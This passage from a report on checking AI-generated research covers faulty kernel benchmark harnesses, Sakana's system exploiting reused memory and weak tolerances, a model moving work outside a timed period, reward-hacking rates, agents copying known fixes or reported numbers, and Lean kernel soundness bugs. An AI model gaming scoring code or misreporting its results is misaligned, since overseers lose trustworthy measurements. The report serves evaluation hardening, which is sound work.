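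Software can keep this record without relying on the agent's account. In Chen and colleagues' system, agents had to describe each method in a short paper before training, and the software locked the text before any results came in. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* describes a similar system, in which a permanent card for each experiment records the prediction and the outcome. Such a system prevents an agent from presenting the best of a thousand experiments as the only one it tried.

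## What happens when the test that scores the work is faulty?

Repeat runs and fresh questions protect a loop from lucky scores, but they don't help when the program that computes the score is wrong, because it will make the same mistake every time. This program, called the evaluation harness, runs an AI system's output and scores the result. If a fault gives some outputs undeservedly high scores, a loop that keeps whatever scores best will tend to keep those outputs.

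The best-documented cases involve kernels, which are small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the GPU chips that train AI models. Kernels seem ideal for an automated loop because faster ones save computing time and their speed looks easy to measure.

### How a harness produces a score

KernelBench is a public benchmark in which an agent tries to produce a faster version of an operation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The test harness runs both versions on random inputs, checks that every number in the new output is within 0.01 of the original, and times both versions. The score is the speedup, the old time divided by the new time.

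METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) describes problems with most of these steps. METR removed 45 of the 250 tasks it used and changed the timing method. A GPU can work on several queues of jobs at once, and a timer that follows only one misses work in the others. METR discarded 17 solutions that used extra queues because it couldn't time them reliably.

A kernel can pass a test without computing anything if its output memory already holds the right answer. This can happen when the harness runs the original version first and then frees the memory that holds its output. The new kernel requests memory for its own output and may receive the same block, with the old answer still in it. If the kernel then does nothing, the harness finds the right answer and records an enormous speedup. METR believed this had happened in one case, which its staff noticed because the result was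 far too fast.

The correctness check can also be too weak. Softmax, a common operation, turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. If the list has thousands of entries, most shares are far below 0.01, so a kernel that returned only zeros could pass a check that allows errors of up to 0.01. KernelBench tested each kernel on inputs of only one size, so a kernel could pass and still fail on every other size.

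Even a correct kernel can get a misleading score if the baseline is poor. One task multiplies an ordinary matrix by a diagonal one, which is zero except on its diagonal. The PyTorch baseline does the full multiplication, including the zeros. With 4,000 entries on the diagonal, that is about 4,000 times as many multiplications as necessary. A kernel that skips the zeros is much faster, but a small change to the PyTorch code also makes it much faster.

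Rare faults in a test matter more when an agent makes many attempts. METR's agent made 300 attempts per problem with most models. If each attempt had a 1% chance of hitting a fault, at least one attempt would hit a fault on about 95% of problems (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and the resulting score could easily beat every score obtained without a fault.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a loop in which language models wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs. The models translated each PyTorch operation into a working kernel and then proposed faster variants. A test harness checked the variants, and the loop then gave the models up to five correct ones, sorted from slowest to fastest, before they proposed more.

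Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, reported that their system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 KernelBench tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks. On their project page, they claimed much larger speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices. They also released more than 17,000 kernels that they described as verified.

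Outsiders ran the released kernels and found the flaw within about two days. In a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited readers, including one who posts as main_horse. It conceded that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases". The system had also exploited faults in the benchmark's tasks. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, compared the system to a student marking their own homework. Sakana apologised, strengthened its harness and promised to revise the paper.

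METR had described its own memory problem only six days before Sakana's announcement. METR's highest speedup after filtering was 30-fold, so a 381-fold speedup should have prompted someone to read that kernel before publication. Sakana's chief executive soon said he expected the true gains to be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

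That September, the company published a fuller analysis, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A newer version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but 1.49 times when the researchers excluded the tasks they considered flawed. They listed 88 flawed tasks, including the triangular multiplication behind the 147-fold claim. Most were listed because a language model judged the baseline inefficient.

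Two of their examples show how a kernel can produce the right output and still deserve little credit. One was 51 times faster than PyTorch because it skipped the zeros in the diagonal matrix. The other was 124 times faster on a task that ended by applying softmax to a single number. That result is always 1, so the kernel simply wrote 1. Better correctness checks would not have caught either kernel, because the fault was in the tasks.

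Some of the gains remained on a new benchmark with varied inputs, where kernels ran up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. On input sizes that the loop hadn't used, kernels for two simple operations lost some of their speed advantage, while those for a more complex part of an image model kept theirs.

### Repairs, and a new way to cheat the clock

Researchers still can't trust the labels in Sakana's archive without checking them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (March 2026) compares a newer system with the archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the paper starts with the fastest kernel marked correct. If a review judges that the kernel gamed the test, the paper rejects it and moves on to the next fastest.

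Newer harnesses close several gaps. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* adds more varied random inputs, changes problem sizes that made timing unreliable, and explains how to rule out physically impossible speeds. For example, if a chip can move 3 terabytes of data a second and an operation must read 6 gigabytes, no correct kernel can finish in under 2 milliseconds.

*AutoKernel* (2026) describes a harness that tests each kernel on five inputs and runs it three times to see whether the output changes. Wafer, a start-up that works on AI-written kernels, caught a faulty kernel with a similar check. The kernel had requested more fast memory than the chip allowed and was reading whatever was stored nearby, so its answers varied between runs. Wafer's check requires identical outputs, so it may also reject sound kernels that add numbers in a different order each time.

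Agents can also make a program look faster without changing the correctness check. In July 2026, the company Fulcrum asked Claude Fable 5 to reduce the time needed to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy, a task much like the picture-sorting one in the running example. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* (2026) reports that the harness showed a 22.0% improvement during the search. The improvement was 7.6% after people removed the changes that affected only the measurement and ran the best program 200 times. Some of the gap may come from noise and differences in timing method.

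| Program and measurement | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Best earlier program | 1.978 |
| Fable's program, preparation included | 1.828 |
| Fable's program, preparation left out | 1.766 |
| Preparation left out, fast machines only | 1.726 |

The 7.6% was a real advance. Fable trained on shrunken pictures first, an idea that nobody had used in the public record for this contest. But it also moved preparation outside the timed period, resubmitted programs to try to get a faster machine, and had the program wait a minute to let the chip cool. In several runs, it used these tricks after finishing its legitimate work and receiving an automatic message to keep improving. Prompting a system to keep making progress until the budget runs out may therefore encourage exploitation.

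### How often models exploit scoring code

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the test's designers didn't intend. METR found it was common among leading models in mid-2025 and tested whether instructions could prevent it. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports the results. The reward hacking rate was 80% with the original instructions and 80% when METR added a request not to cheat. It was 70% when METR asked the model not to reward hack, but 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer probably intended. Some of these differences could be noise, but no wording brought the rate below 70%.

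Newer models still do this. Rogero cites METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one coding test in February and March 2026. In June, the software company Cursor had an AI auditor examine 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a benchmark of real software problems. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In one example from Cursor, an agent found the official fix in the project's stored history and copied it. Cursor has since built a harness that hides this history.

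GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. On one task, the model used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. These rates come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. Rogero notes conflicting evidence on whether more capable models cheat more often.

Many tests are easy to exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that leading models, given only the task description, could cheat on 323 of them (16%).

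Unfair tests also encourage cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by editing the tests or copying out the answers. For a few problems, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers, sometimes an arbitrary one. Agents cheated much more often on these problems. When a test rejects correct work, cheating may be the only way to pass, so fixing such tests could also reduce cheating.

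### An error that agents found themselves

The bound checker in Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment was also faulty. It accepted invalid steps until other agents audited it. When its 269 certificates were rechecked, 81 (30%) failed.

A fault in a checker can invalidate many results, whereas a mistake in one proof usually affects only that proof and whatever builds on it. The agents had to examine the checker to find the problem, since nobody showed any of the bounds to be false and reading them would not have revealed it. If the claim is that someone has proved a bound, accepting it with an invalid certificate is a false accept even when the bound is correct.

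The agents caught this fault, but that is only weak evidence that they would catch the next one, because nobody knows how many similar faults they missed. People can reduce that risk by making the checker small enough for them to inspect thoroughly.

### Tests that are too narrow

A test can give misleading scores even if nobody exploits it. In August 2025, METR evaluated code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for 18 real tasks in open-source projects. The code passed the projects' tests in 38% of attempts, but METR judged none of it fit to merge as it stood. Common problems included inadequate tests of the new code, poor formatting and low overall quality. Most of these problems would not make a program give the wrong answer, but they would make the code harder for other people to maintain.

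Tests can also be so narrow that they reject correct solutions. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of software problems, had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which could lower a model's score. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, so a high score could reflect memory.

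Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched *FrontierCode 2.0* in October 2026 to grade code changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%. Passing ordinary tests is therefore still a poor reason to skip review of code that other people will have to maintain.

### Testing the harness first

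Before a lab relies on a harness to score an AI research loop's work, it can test the harness on submissions whose correct scores are already known. For a kernel harness, these might include the following.

| Planted submission | Correct result | Likely fault if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| The unchanged baseline | Speedup of about 1 | Unfair timing |
| A kernel that writes no output | Rejection | Reused memory |
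| A kernel that returns only zeros | Rejection | Loose tolerance |
| A kernel that works for one input size | Rejection | Narrow inputs |
| A sound kernel with a different method | Acceptance | Overly strict check |

Agents can write most of these planted submissions and look for new attacks. Zhong and colleagues automate the process with a loop in which a hacker tries to beat the test harness and a fixer repairs it. But planted submissions reveal only the kinds of fault that a person or agent designed them to test.

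The next step is to have another person or agent write a second harness from the task description, without seeing the first one's code. Both harnesses then score the same submissions, and any difference in their scores needs an explanation. This can expose timing mistakes and coding errors, but it won't expose an unfair baseline that the task description specifies.

The lab should also keep a second scorer hidden from the loop and run it on the top-scoring results, using different input sizes, another machine and a tighter tolerance. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes a program that was supposed to be 40% faster but was four times slower on the hidden tests that seemed to matter. Hidden tests are less useful for spotting deliberate cheating. Gabor and colleagues found that they added little to an AI judge that read the code, at least on problems with clear requirements.

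Finally, people should read the code behind any result that looks too good. This would probably have caught Sakana's largest errors, but it would miss small ones. Fable's cooling trick saved only about 0.009 seconds, or half a percent of the training time. Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of winning results that look ordinary.

AI systems can already do much of the work in each step, but people still have to decide what the score should measure. For example, whether to count preparation time depends on how someone will use the program. People also have to prevent the agents from accessing the hidden scorer and settle disputes about the rules. Prime Intellect recorded around 100 human interventions while two agents competed to speed up language model training. Most were progress checks, which a monitoring agent later took over, but people also stepped in when the agents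 broke the contest's rules.

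## When can a small trusted program replace a human checker?

Mathematicians can check a proof with a proof assistant, a program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic and is much harder to fool than a speed benchmark. The part that does the checking can be small enough for one person to read. If that part works, nobody needs to trust or even understand whatever wrote the proof. How far proof assistants can replace reviewers in AI research depends on how many of the field's claims people can write as theorems.

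### The de Bruijn criterion

The de Bruijn criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, who built one of the first proof checkers in the late 1960s. It allows a system of any size to search for a proof, provided that the system writes the proof out in full and a small, separate program can check it. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes a definition by Barendregt and Wiedijk that allows a proof of several megabytes as long as the checker is small. Someone who distrusts the proof completely can write their own checker.

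A trusted checker saves human effort only if it is easier to read than the proofs it checks. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, recalls J Moore's remark that the code of NQTHM, an early prover, was once longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a doubter would have done better to read the proofs.

Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for the proof assistant Lean, is 112.1 million lines long when written out in full, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*. Someone reading one line a second without a break would need three and a half years to finish it. Lean's checking program, which is several thousand lines long, checks the library in about 34 minutes.

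### A proof in Lean

Suppose p stands for "the model is accurate" and q for "the model is fast". An engineer wants a proof that "p and q" implies "q and p". The engineer writes the first line below, and an AI model writes the rest.

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The last three lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. Lean runs them and produces a proof term, which is the proof itself:

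```
fun p q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a piece of code, called a term, with that type. The program that checks proof terms is called the kernel (unrelated to GPU kernels). The kernel works out a term's type from its parts. Here h is a proof of "p and q", so h.right is a proof of q and h.left is a proof of p. And.intro joins two proofs in the order given, so the whole term proves "q and p". That matches the engineer's line, so the kernel accepts it. If the model had put h.left first, the term would have proved "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it.

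A faulty tactic can waste time but can't make a correct kernel accept an invalid proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4* (ammkrn) therefore leaves tactics off the list of things users have to trust.

### The LCF design

Storing whole proofs was once impractical. Robin Milner's Stanford LCF, from 1972, ran on a computer that could address little more than a megabyte, and its proofs filled the memory. The next version, Edinburgh LCF, carried out each proof step but kept only the resulting theorem.

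To keep this safe, the kernel defines a protected type of data called a theorem, as *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) describes. Other code can create a theorem only by having the kernel apply a rule of logic to axioms or existing theorems. In the example, an AI-written program would call one rule to extract q, another to extract p and a third to join them, because it couldn't declare the result a theorem itself.

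The drawback is that an LCF-style system leaves nothing for a sceptic to recheck. The AI's code also runs in the same program as the kernel, so people have to trust the programming language to keep the two apart. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the AI hands over a proof file that people can check on a machine the AI never touched. This design is therefore safer for work from an untrusted agent.

### The trusted base

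The trusted base is everything that has to be right for a checker's verdict to deserve belief.

| Part | What could go wrong | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | It accepts an invalid step | Use several independent kernels |
| Logic and axioms | An added axiom contradicts the others, so anything follows | List the axioms that the proof uses |
| Statement and definitions | They don't mean what people think | Have people read them |
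| Compiler | It mistranslates the kernel | Use kernels in different languages |
| Hardware and operating system | A fault changes the verdict | Repeat the check on another machine |
| Software around the kernel | It displays or passes on the wrong thing | Export the proof and check it elsewhere |

Lean proofs normally use at most three standard axioms. An unfinished proof contains a placeholder called "sorry", which shows up as an extra axiom. Lean can also run a long calculation as compiled code and accept the answer without a kernel check. Lean's compiler then becomes part of the trusted base, and outside checkers can't verify the proof.

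Lean's reference manual recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone the lab trusts first writes a file with the statement to be proved and a blank for the proof. Comparator builds the AI's submission in a sandbox, exports the proof and checks it outside the sandbox. It accepts the proof only if the statement and all the definitions it depends on match the original, the proof uses only permitted axioms, and it passes every chosen kernel's check.

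### Bugs in the checkers

Kernels have bugs too, and AI is helping people find them. On 22 July 2026, the Lean project fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean (2026). The bug let hostile code make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which any statement follows. The code had to run in the same process as the kernel, so the bug didn't affect comparator.

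A worse bug emerged three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited the way the kernel handled a complicated kind of data type. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", and the developers had a fix an hour after the report.

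This bug also worked against comparator. An independent kernel, nanoda, didn't have the bug but also accepted the disproof, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. One proof can exploit a bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time, according to release notes from Lean (2026).

If two kernels each accept one in 1,000 bad proofs and their errors are independent, only one bad proof in a million would get past both. The Collatz case shows why that calculation is too optimistic when someone is searching for such a proof.

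In the third case, the fault was outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up text strings. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how it led Lean 4.33.1 to display the tick marks of a checked proof beside a nonsensical argument for the theorem. Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

In all three cases, proofs or code exploited a particular fault. An honest mistake in an argument is very unlikely to trigger such a fault, so the kernels remain far more reliable than human referees at catching ordinary errors.

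More checkers should make exploits harder to find. Lean Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers, written in languages from Rust to COBOL, on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Fifteen, including Lean's official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs. This is only weak evidence that they have no unknown bugs, because some of the tests are based on old bugs. Nanoda used to accept one of the invalid proofs, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*.

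The 36 checkers are not fully independent either. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, lean4lean derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs. But lean4lean is written in Lean, so people can prove theorems about its code. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2024) reports a proof that parts of it are correct.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Pollack separates the question of whether a machine-checked proof file is a valid derivation in the stated logic from the question of whether the theorem means what people say it means. A program can decide the first but not the second, because the second involves comparing a formula with an informal idea. The specification gap is the difference between what the program checked and what people meant to establish.

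To judge what a proof means, according to Pollack, readers need only the final statement, its assumptions and every definition the statement relies on, directly or through other definitions. They can skip any lemma that appears only within the proof. Understanding the statement is no harder than before, because people have to do the same for an ordinary theorem.

Suppose a lab asks an agent for a fast program that sorts lists of numbers, along with a proof that it works. The lab writes the requirement as "for every list, the program's output is in ascending order". The agent submits this:

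```
def fastSort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
```

The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the theorem is true, and every sound kernel will accept its one-line proof. The lab forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. Once it adds that condition, the program fails on the list [2, 1], so no proof exists.

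Mistakes in definitions are harder to spot. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. A lab might write "new steps − old steps = 0" to state that two programs take the same number of steps. A proof of that formula would show only that the new program takes no more steps than the old one.

Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, warns that AI models also sometimes rewrite a statement into an easier one and prove that instead. Comparator catches the switch if someone wrote the original statement in advance, but not if the agent also translated the problem into Lean. Other tricks ammkrn describes include altering a definition deep in a library and using characters that look alike. Paulson argues for readable proofs partly because a wrong definition tends to make the argument go in an unexpected direction, which a person can notice.

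### From Kepler to 2026

In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement packs equal balls more densely than the pyramid a greengrocer makes with oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. A panel of 12 referees spent years on it and reported being 99% certain it was correct, but they couldn't certify the calculations.

Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to check the whole proof by machine. It used two LCF-style proof assistants, Isabelle and HOL Light, and HOL Light's kernel has only about 400 lines. A sceptic could read those lines and the statement of the theorem, which is much more manageable than the check that the referees could not complete.

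Translating a proof into this form used to take so long that few mathematicians did it. AI has changed that.

| Proof | Who formalised it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | People | 11 years |
| Main theorem of liquid vector spaces | People | 19 months |
| Blowup in the forced Navier-Stokes equations | AI | 17 hours |

The proof in the middle row began as a challenge from the mathematician Peter Scholze in December 2020 and was finished in July 2022 (Commelin, 2022). Differences in length and difficulty among the three proofs can't account for most of the gap. In 2008, Hales gave the usual benchmark for human formalisation as one week per textbook page. At that rate, the 166-page Navier-Stokes report would have taken one person more than three years.

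In September 2026, OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About ten thousand agents took 88 hours to prove that when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid, the flow can blow up, meaning that some quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that reviewers still have to compare the Lean statement with the mathematical claim. That comparison matters here because most people who talk about the Navier-Stokes problem mean the version without an outside force, which the theorem doesn't cover. A kernel would accept the proof whichever version readers had in mind.

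Lean Kernel Arena's tests include a 1.5-gigabyte file called "navier-stokes-euler", which presumably contains this proof or closely related ones. The official kernel checks it in about 11 minutes. Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept it and eight don't complete the test. Only lean4lean rejects it, which the Arena counts as a false reject.

People read more of an earlier proof. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a particular line, up from a previous best of about 42%. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of them do. Claude's work ran to about 31 million tokens. Mathematicians read and condensed the argument, and reviewers looked for specific gaps before Lean checked the proof. Their reading helped make the argument easier for other people to follow, but once Lean had accepted the proof, nobody needed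 to reread every step to know the result was true.

OpenAI has said that the model behind the Navier-Stokes proof also resolved more than 100 other open problems. If all of those proofs are in Lean, people can confirm the results by reading about 100 statements and the definitions they use. Learning why the results are true takes much longer, and Ravi expects human understanding to become the bottleneck.

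### Which parts of AI research can have certificates

A certificate is evidence that makes a claim easy to check, even if the evidence was hard to find. Several kinds are useful in AI research.

Some certificates show that an algorithm is correct. Ding and colleagues give the example of AlphaTensor, an AI system that searches for ways to multiply matrices in fewer steps and accepts only those that are algebraically valid. One method for two-by-two matrices uses seven multiplications instead of eight, and anyone can check it by expanding the formulas. AI research has many claims of this kind about exact operations.

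Theorems about training are less useful because they need assumptions. For example, gradient descent improves a model by repeatedly moving its weights in the direction that lowers its error fastest. If the error f is a convex (bowl-shaped) function whose slope never changes faster than a constant L, and each step has size 1/L, then after k steps

f(x<sub>k</sub>) − f(x\*) ≤ L‖x<sub>0</sub> − x\*‖² / (2k),

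where x<sub>0</sub> is the starting point and x\* is the best one. Lean could check every step of the proof. But the error of a neural network is not convex, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the engineer's image classifier.

Numerical certificates support claims about bounds. For example, an agent claiming that x² − 4x + 7 is never less than 3 can supply the identity x² − 4x + 7 = (x − 2)² + 3, which a program can check by multiplying out the bracket. A square is never negative, so the bound holds. The checker still has to be sound, as the faulty one in Gusev and Bernal Neira's project showed.

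Certificates can also be very large. Heule, Kullmann and Marek studied whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured in two colours so that no a, b and c with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. For n = 7,824, the certificate is a colouring that works. For n = 7,825, no such colouring exists, and the certificate proving this took up about 200 terabytes, though a fairly simple program could still check it.

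### Verified code and proof-carrying code

In 1997, George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, a way to check software from untrusted sources. The computer's owner publishes a safety rule, the supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the rule, and a small checker on the owner's machine verifies the proof before the program runs. A lab could likewise require each agent-written training program to come with a proof that it never reads the test labels. This would prevent one kind of cheating without anyone reading the program, but writing such a rule for a large machine-learning library would be difficult.

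Such proofs cover only what their specifications mention. In April 2026, kirancodes (2026) fed malformed files to lean-zip, a file-compression library with Lean proofs, and found two bugs. In one, a 156-byte file could make Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses, overrun a block of memory. In the other, lean-zip's archive reader used a size written in the file without checking it, so an attacker could crash the program. Neither bug contradicted any theorem, because the first was in the trusted base and the second was in code that had no specification.

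### Proofs that a computation took place

Cryptographic proofs can show that a particular program, run on particular data, produced a particular output. The reader doesn't have to repeat the run.

A short check can verify a long calculation, as an example with matrices shows. Suppose an agent claims that C is the product of A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Ordinary multiplication of A and B takes a billion small multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about three million. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 tries, each with a new random list, miss the error less than once in a million.

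The agent must not know r in advance, or it could design a wrong C that passes. Pollack makes the same point about randomised proofs in general, because whoever wrote down the coin tosses could have faked them. Cryptographic systems avoid this problem by computing the random choices from a digital fingerprint of the agent's work, which changes unpredictably whenever the work does.

This is still poorly suited to large training runs. Producing the proof takes far more computing than the original computation, and most systems rely on exact arithmetic, while GPUs round their results. The software that verifies these systems can also be wrong. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a misplaced check in a widely used logic solver that could have invalidated proofs about such programs.

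### "This method trains better models"

A certificate can settle a claim about a fixed program or a finished calculation. But "this method trains better models" is also a claim about runs that nobody has done, on other data, with larger models and different hardware. The next run could fail no matter how many past runs succeeded. A theorem could cover future runs, but only by assuming something about future data that no program can check.

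Parts of the claim can still have certificates. Suppose an agent reports that a higher learning rate trains the picture-sorting model faster.

| Part of the claim | Possible certificate | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The code makes the change described | Proof about the code | Whether the description is what the engineer wanted |
| This code, data and seed produced this model | Cryptographic proof | What other seeds would produce |
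| The model gets 9,610 of 10,000 test images right | Cryptographic proof | Whether the test labels are correct |
| Its accuracy on new images is close to 96.1% | Theorem about random samples | Whether new images resemble the test images |
| Training took 25 seconds | None, only a trusted clock | Time on other machines |
| The change will help larger models | None | Whether it does |

The first three rows would let a lab drop much of the reading that reviewers now do, including tracing a reported number to its run. The last row usually makes the result worth having, and it depends on experiments. Ding and colleagues describe Eureka, a system that keeps AI-written training code only when training measurably improves. That test is useful, but code can pass it by chance, which can't happen with AlphaTensor's algebraic check.

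Certified runs would not remove the winner's curse either, because an agent could certify only its luckiest run. To prevent this, the lab would have to fix the list of runs in advance and require a certificate for each.

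## Can automated replication replace human verification?

A certificate can't show that a training method will help in runs nobody has done, but agents can test the method in more runs. Agents can now rerun most working research code, though they are much worse at rebuilding a method from a written description. A successful replication also proves little if the agent repeats the original mistake.

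### Three kinds of replication

Suppose a paper reports that a higher learning rate cuts the picture-sorting model's training time from 25 seconds to 24. An agent could test this in three ways.

| Test | What the agent does | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Runs the authors' code on their data | Invented or miscopied numbers, missing files | Bugs in the code, such as a faulty timer |
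| Reimplementation | Writes new code from the paper's description | Bugs in the original code, steps the paper left out | Bad data, a poorly designed experiment |
| New-data test | Tries the method on other pictures or models | Results that hold for only one dataset or model | An unfair comparison that the new test repeats |

An agent that reuses less of a study's code and data can expose more errors, but there are also more reasons why a sound claim might fail to replicate. If rerunning the original code on the same data gives a very different number, something is probably wrong with the code or the paper. But if the method fails on new images, the original result may still be correct for the old ones.

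Researchers disagree about which of these tests to call reproduction and which to call replication (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025, *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*).

### Rerunning published code

*CORE-Bench* (2024) measures how well agents rerun research from computer science, medicine and social science. In its hardest version, an agent gets a paper's code, data and a README file with the authors' brief instructions. It must install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results.

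Agents succeeded on the benchmark about 20% of the time in 2024. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a score of 35.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Anthropic reports that AI systems saturated the benchmark, scoring close to 100%, fifteen months after the 20% result.

Agents could earn some of those points through shortcuts. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read agents' logs and found 15 errors in the 45 hardest tasks, such as wrong official answers. They also found 20 tasks with shortcuts, some of which let an agent read the answer from a results file without running anything. The best agent solved all 39 tasks in their corrected set, so shortcuts don't explain the high scores. Scores also depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the tasks in Codex but only 51% in an older agent program.

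CORE-Bench takes its papers from Code Ocean, a site for code that is ready to run. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) notes that this favours projects that already reproduce. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) used messier material from 54 papers, whose code often relied on missing packages or on folders that existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code answered 93.4% of 221 tasks correctly and got every task right for 78% of the papers. Codex answered 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 35.8% of the papers. The researchers had included only results that came out the same in three manual runs, apart from ten tasks that nobody could reproduce because data or code was missing.

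Across three runs of those ten tasks, Claude Code recognised every time that it couldn't reproduce the result. When the researchers also gave it the published paper, it recognised this in only 19 of 30 attempts and tended to copy the expected number from the paper instead. This is a serious weakness, because an agent that copies the reported number will pass a false claim. The sample is small, but a lab can easily avoid the problem by hiding the reported result until the agent has finished.

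Instructions can have a similar effect. When the researchers told agents to explore reasonable alternative analyses and choose the results closest to the paper's, Codex recognised the impossible tasks in 18 attempts, down from 27 of 30 with the paper alone. Claude Code recognised them in 21, about the same as before.

Agents also can't reliably identify which of their reruns need checking. In repeated runs by Nadgir and colleagues, agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence was no better than random guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones.

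### Rebuilding a method from its description

PaperBench, from 2025, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers without the authors' code. The original authors helped write detailed marking schemes that give credit for partial replications. According to Alizadeh and colleagues, the best agent scored 27% and human experts 41%. LMR-Bench and ReplicationBench, also from 2025, set related tasks in language-model research and astrophysics.

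*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, shows how much the original authors' materials help. It tests agents on one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. To pass, an agent had to run an experiment itself and get close enough to the reported number.

| What the authors released | What the agent had to do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the code | 41% |
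| Code and data | Train the model | 27% |
| No code, but public data | Write the method and train the model | 15% |

The researchers left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the leading agents could probably do better. The 41% also isn't directly comparable with CORE-Bench scores, because these agents had to work out the experiment's settings and manage their own computing time.

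The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 attempts, was to write the method without checking any of it against the paper's numbers. Unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so most agents stopped well before reaching the limit. For comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running human effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. The two sets of papers were different, but the gap in success rates is large.

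*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a system that makes agents more persistent by preventing them from finishing until they have recorded evidence for each claim. *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* reports that agents matched all 158 of their recorded targets in twelve attempts at four papers. However, they divided the same paper into different targets on different attempts, and some attempts came closer to the published numbers than others. The papers date from 2016 to 2023 and describe established methods, so the models' training data probably included similar code.

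### Trying new data or models

To replicate a claim with new data, an agent must decide what would count as a fair test of it. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests agents on this task with 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The agent has to find the new data itself, as a human researcher would. The benchmark divides each attempt into three stages and gives partial credit, which helps show where an attempt went wrong.

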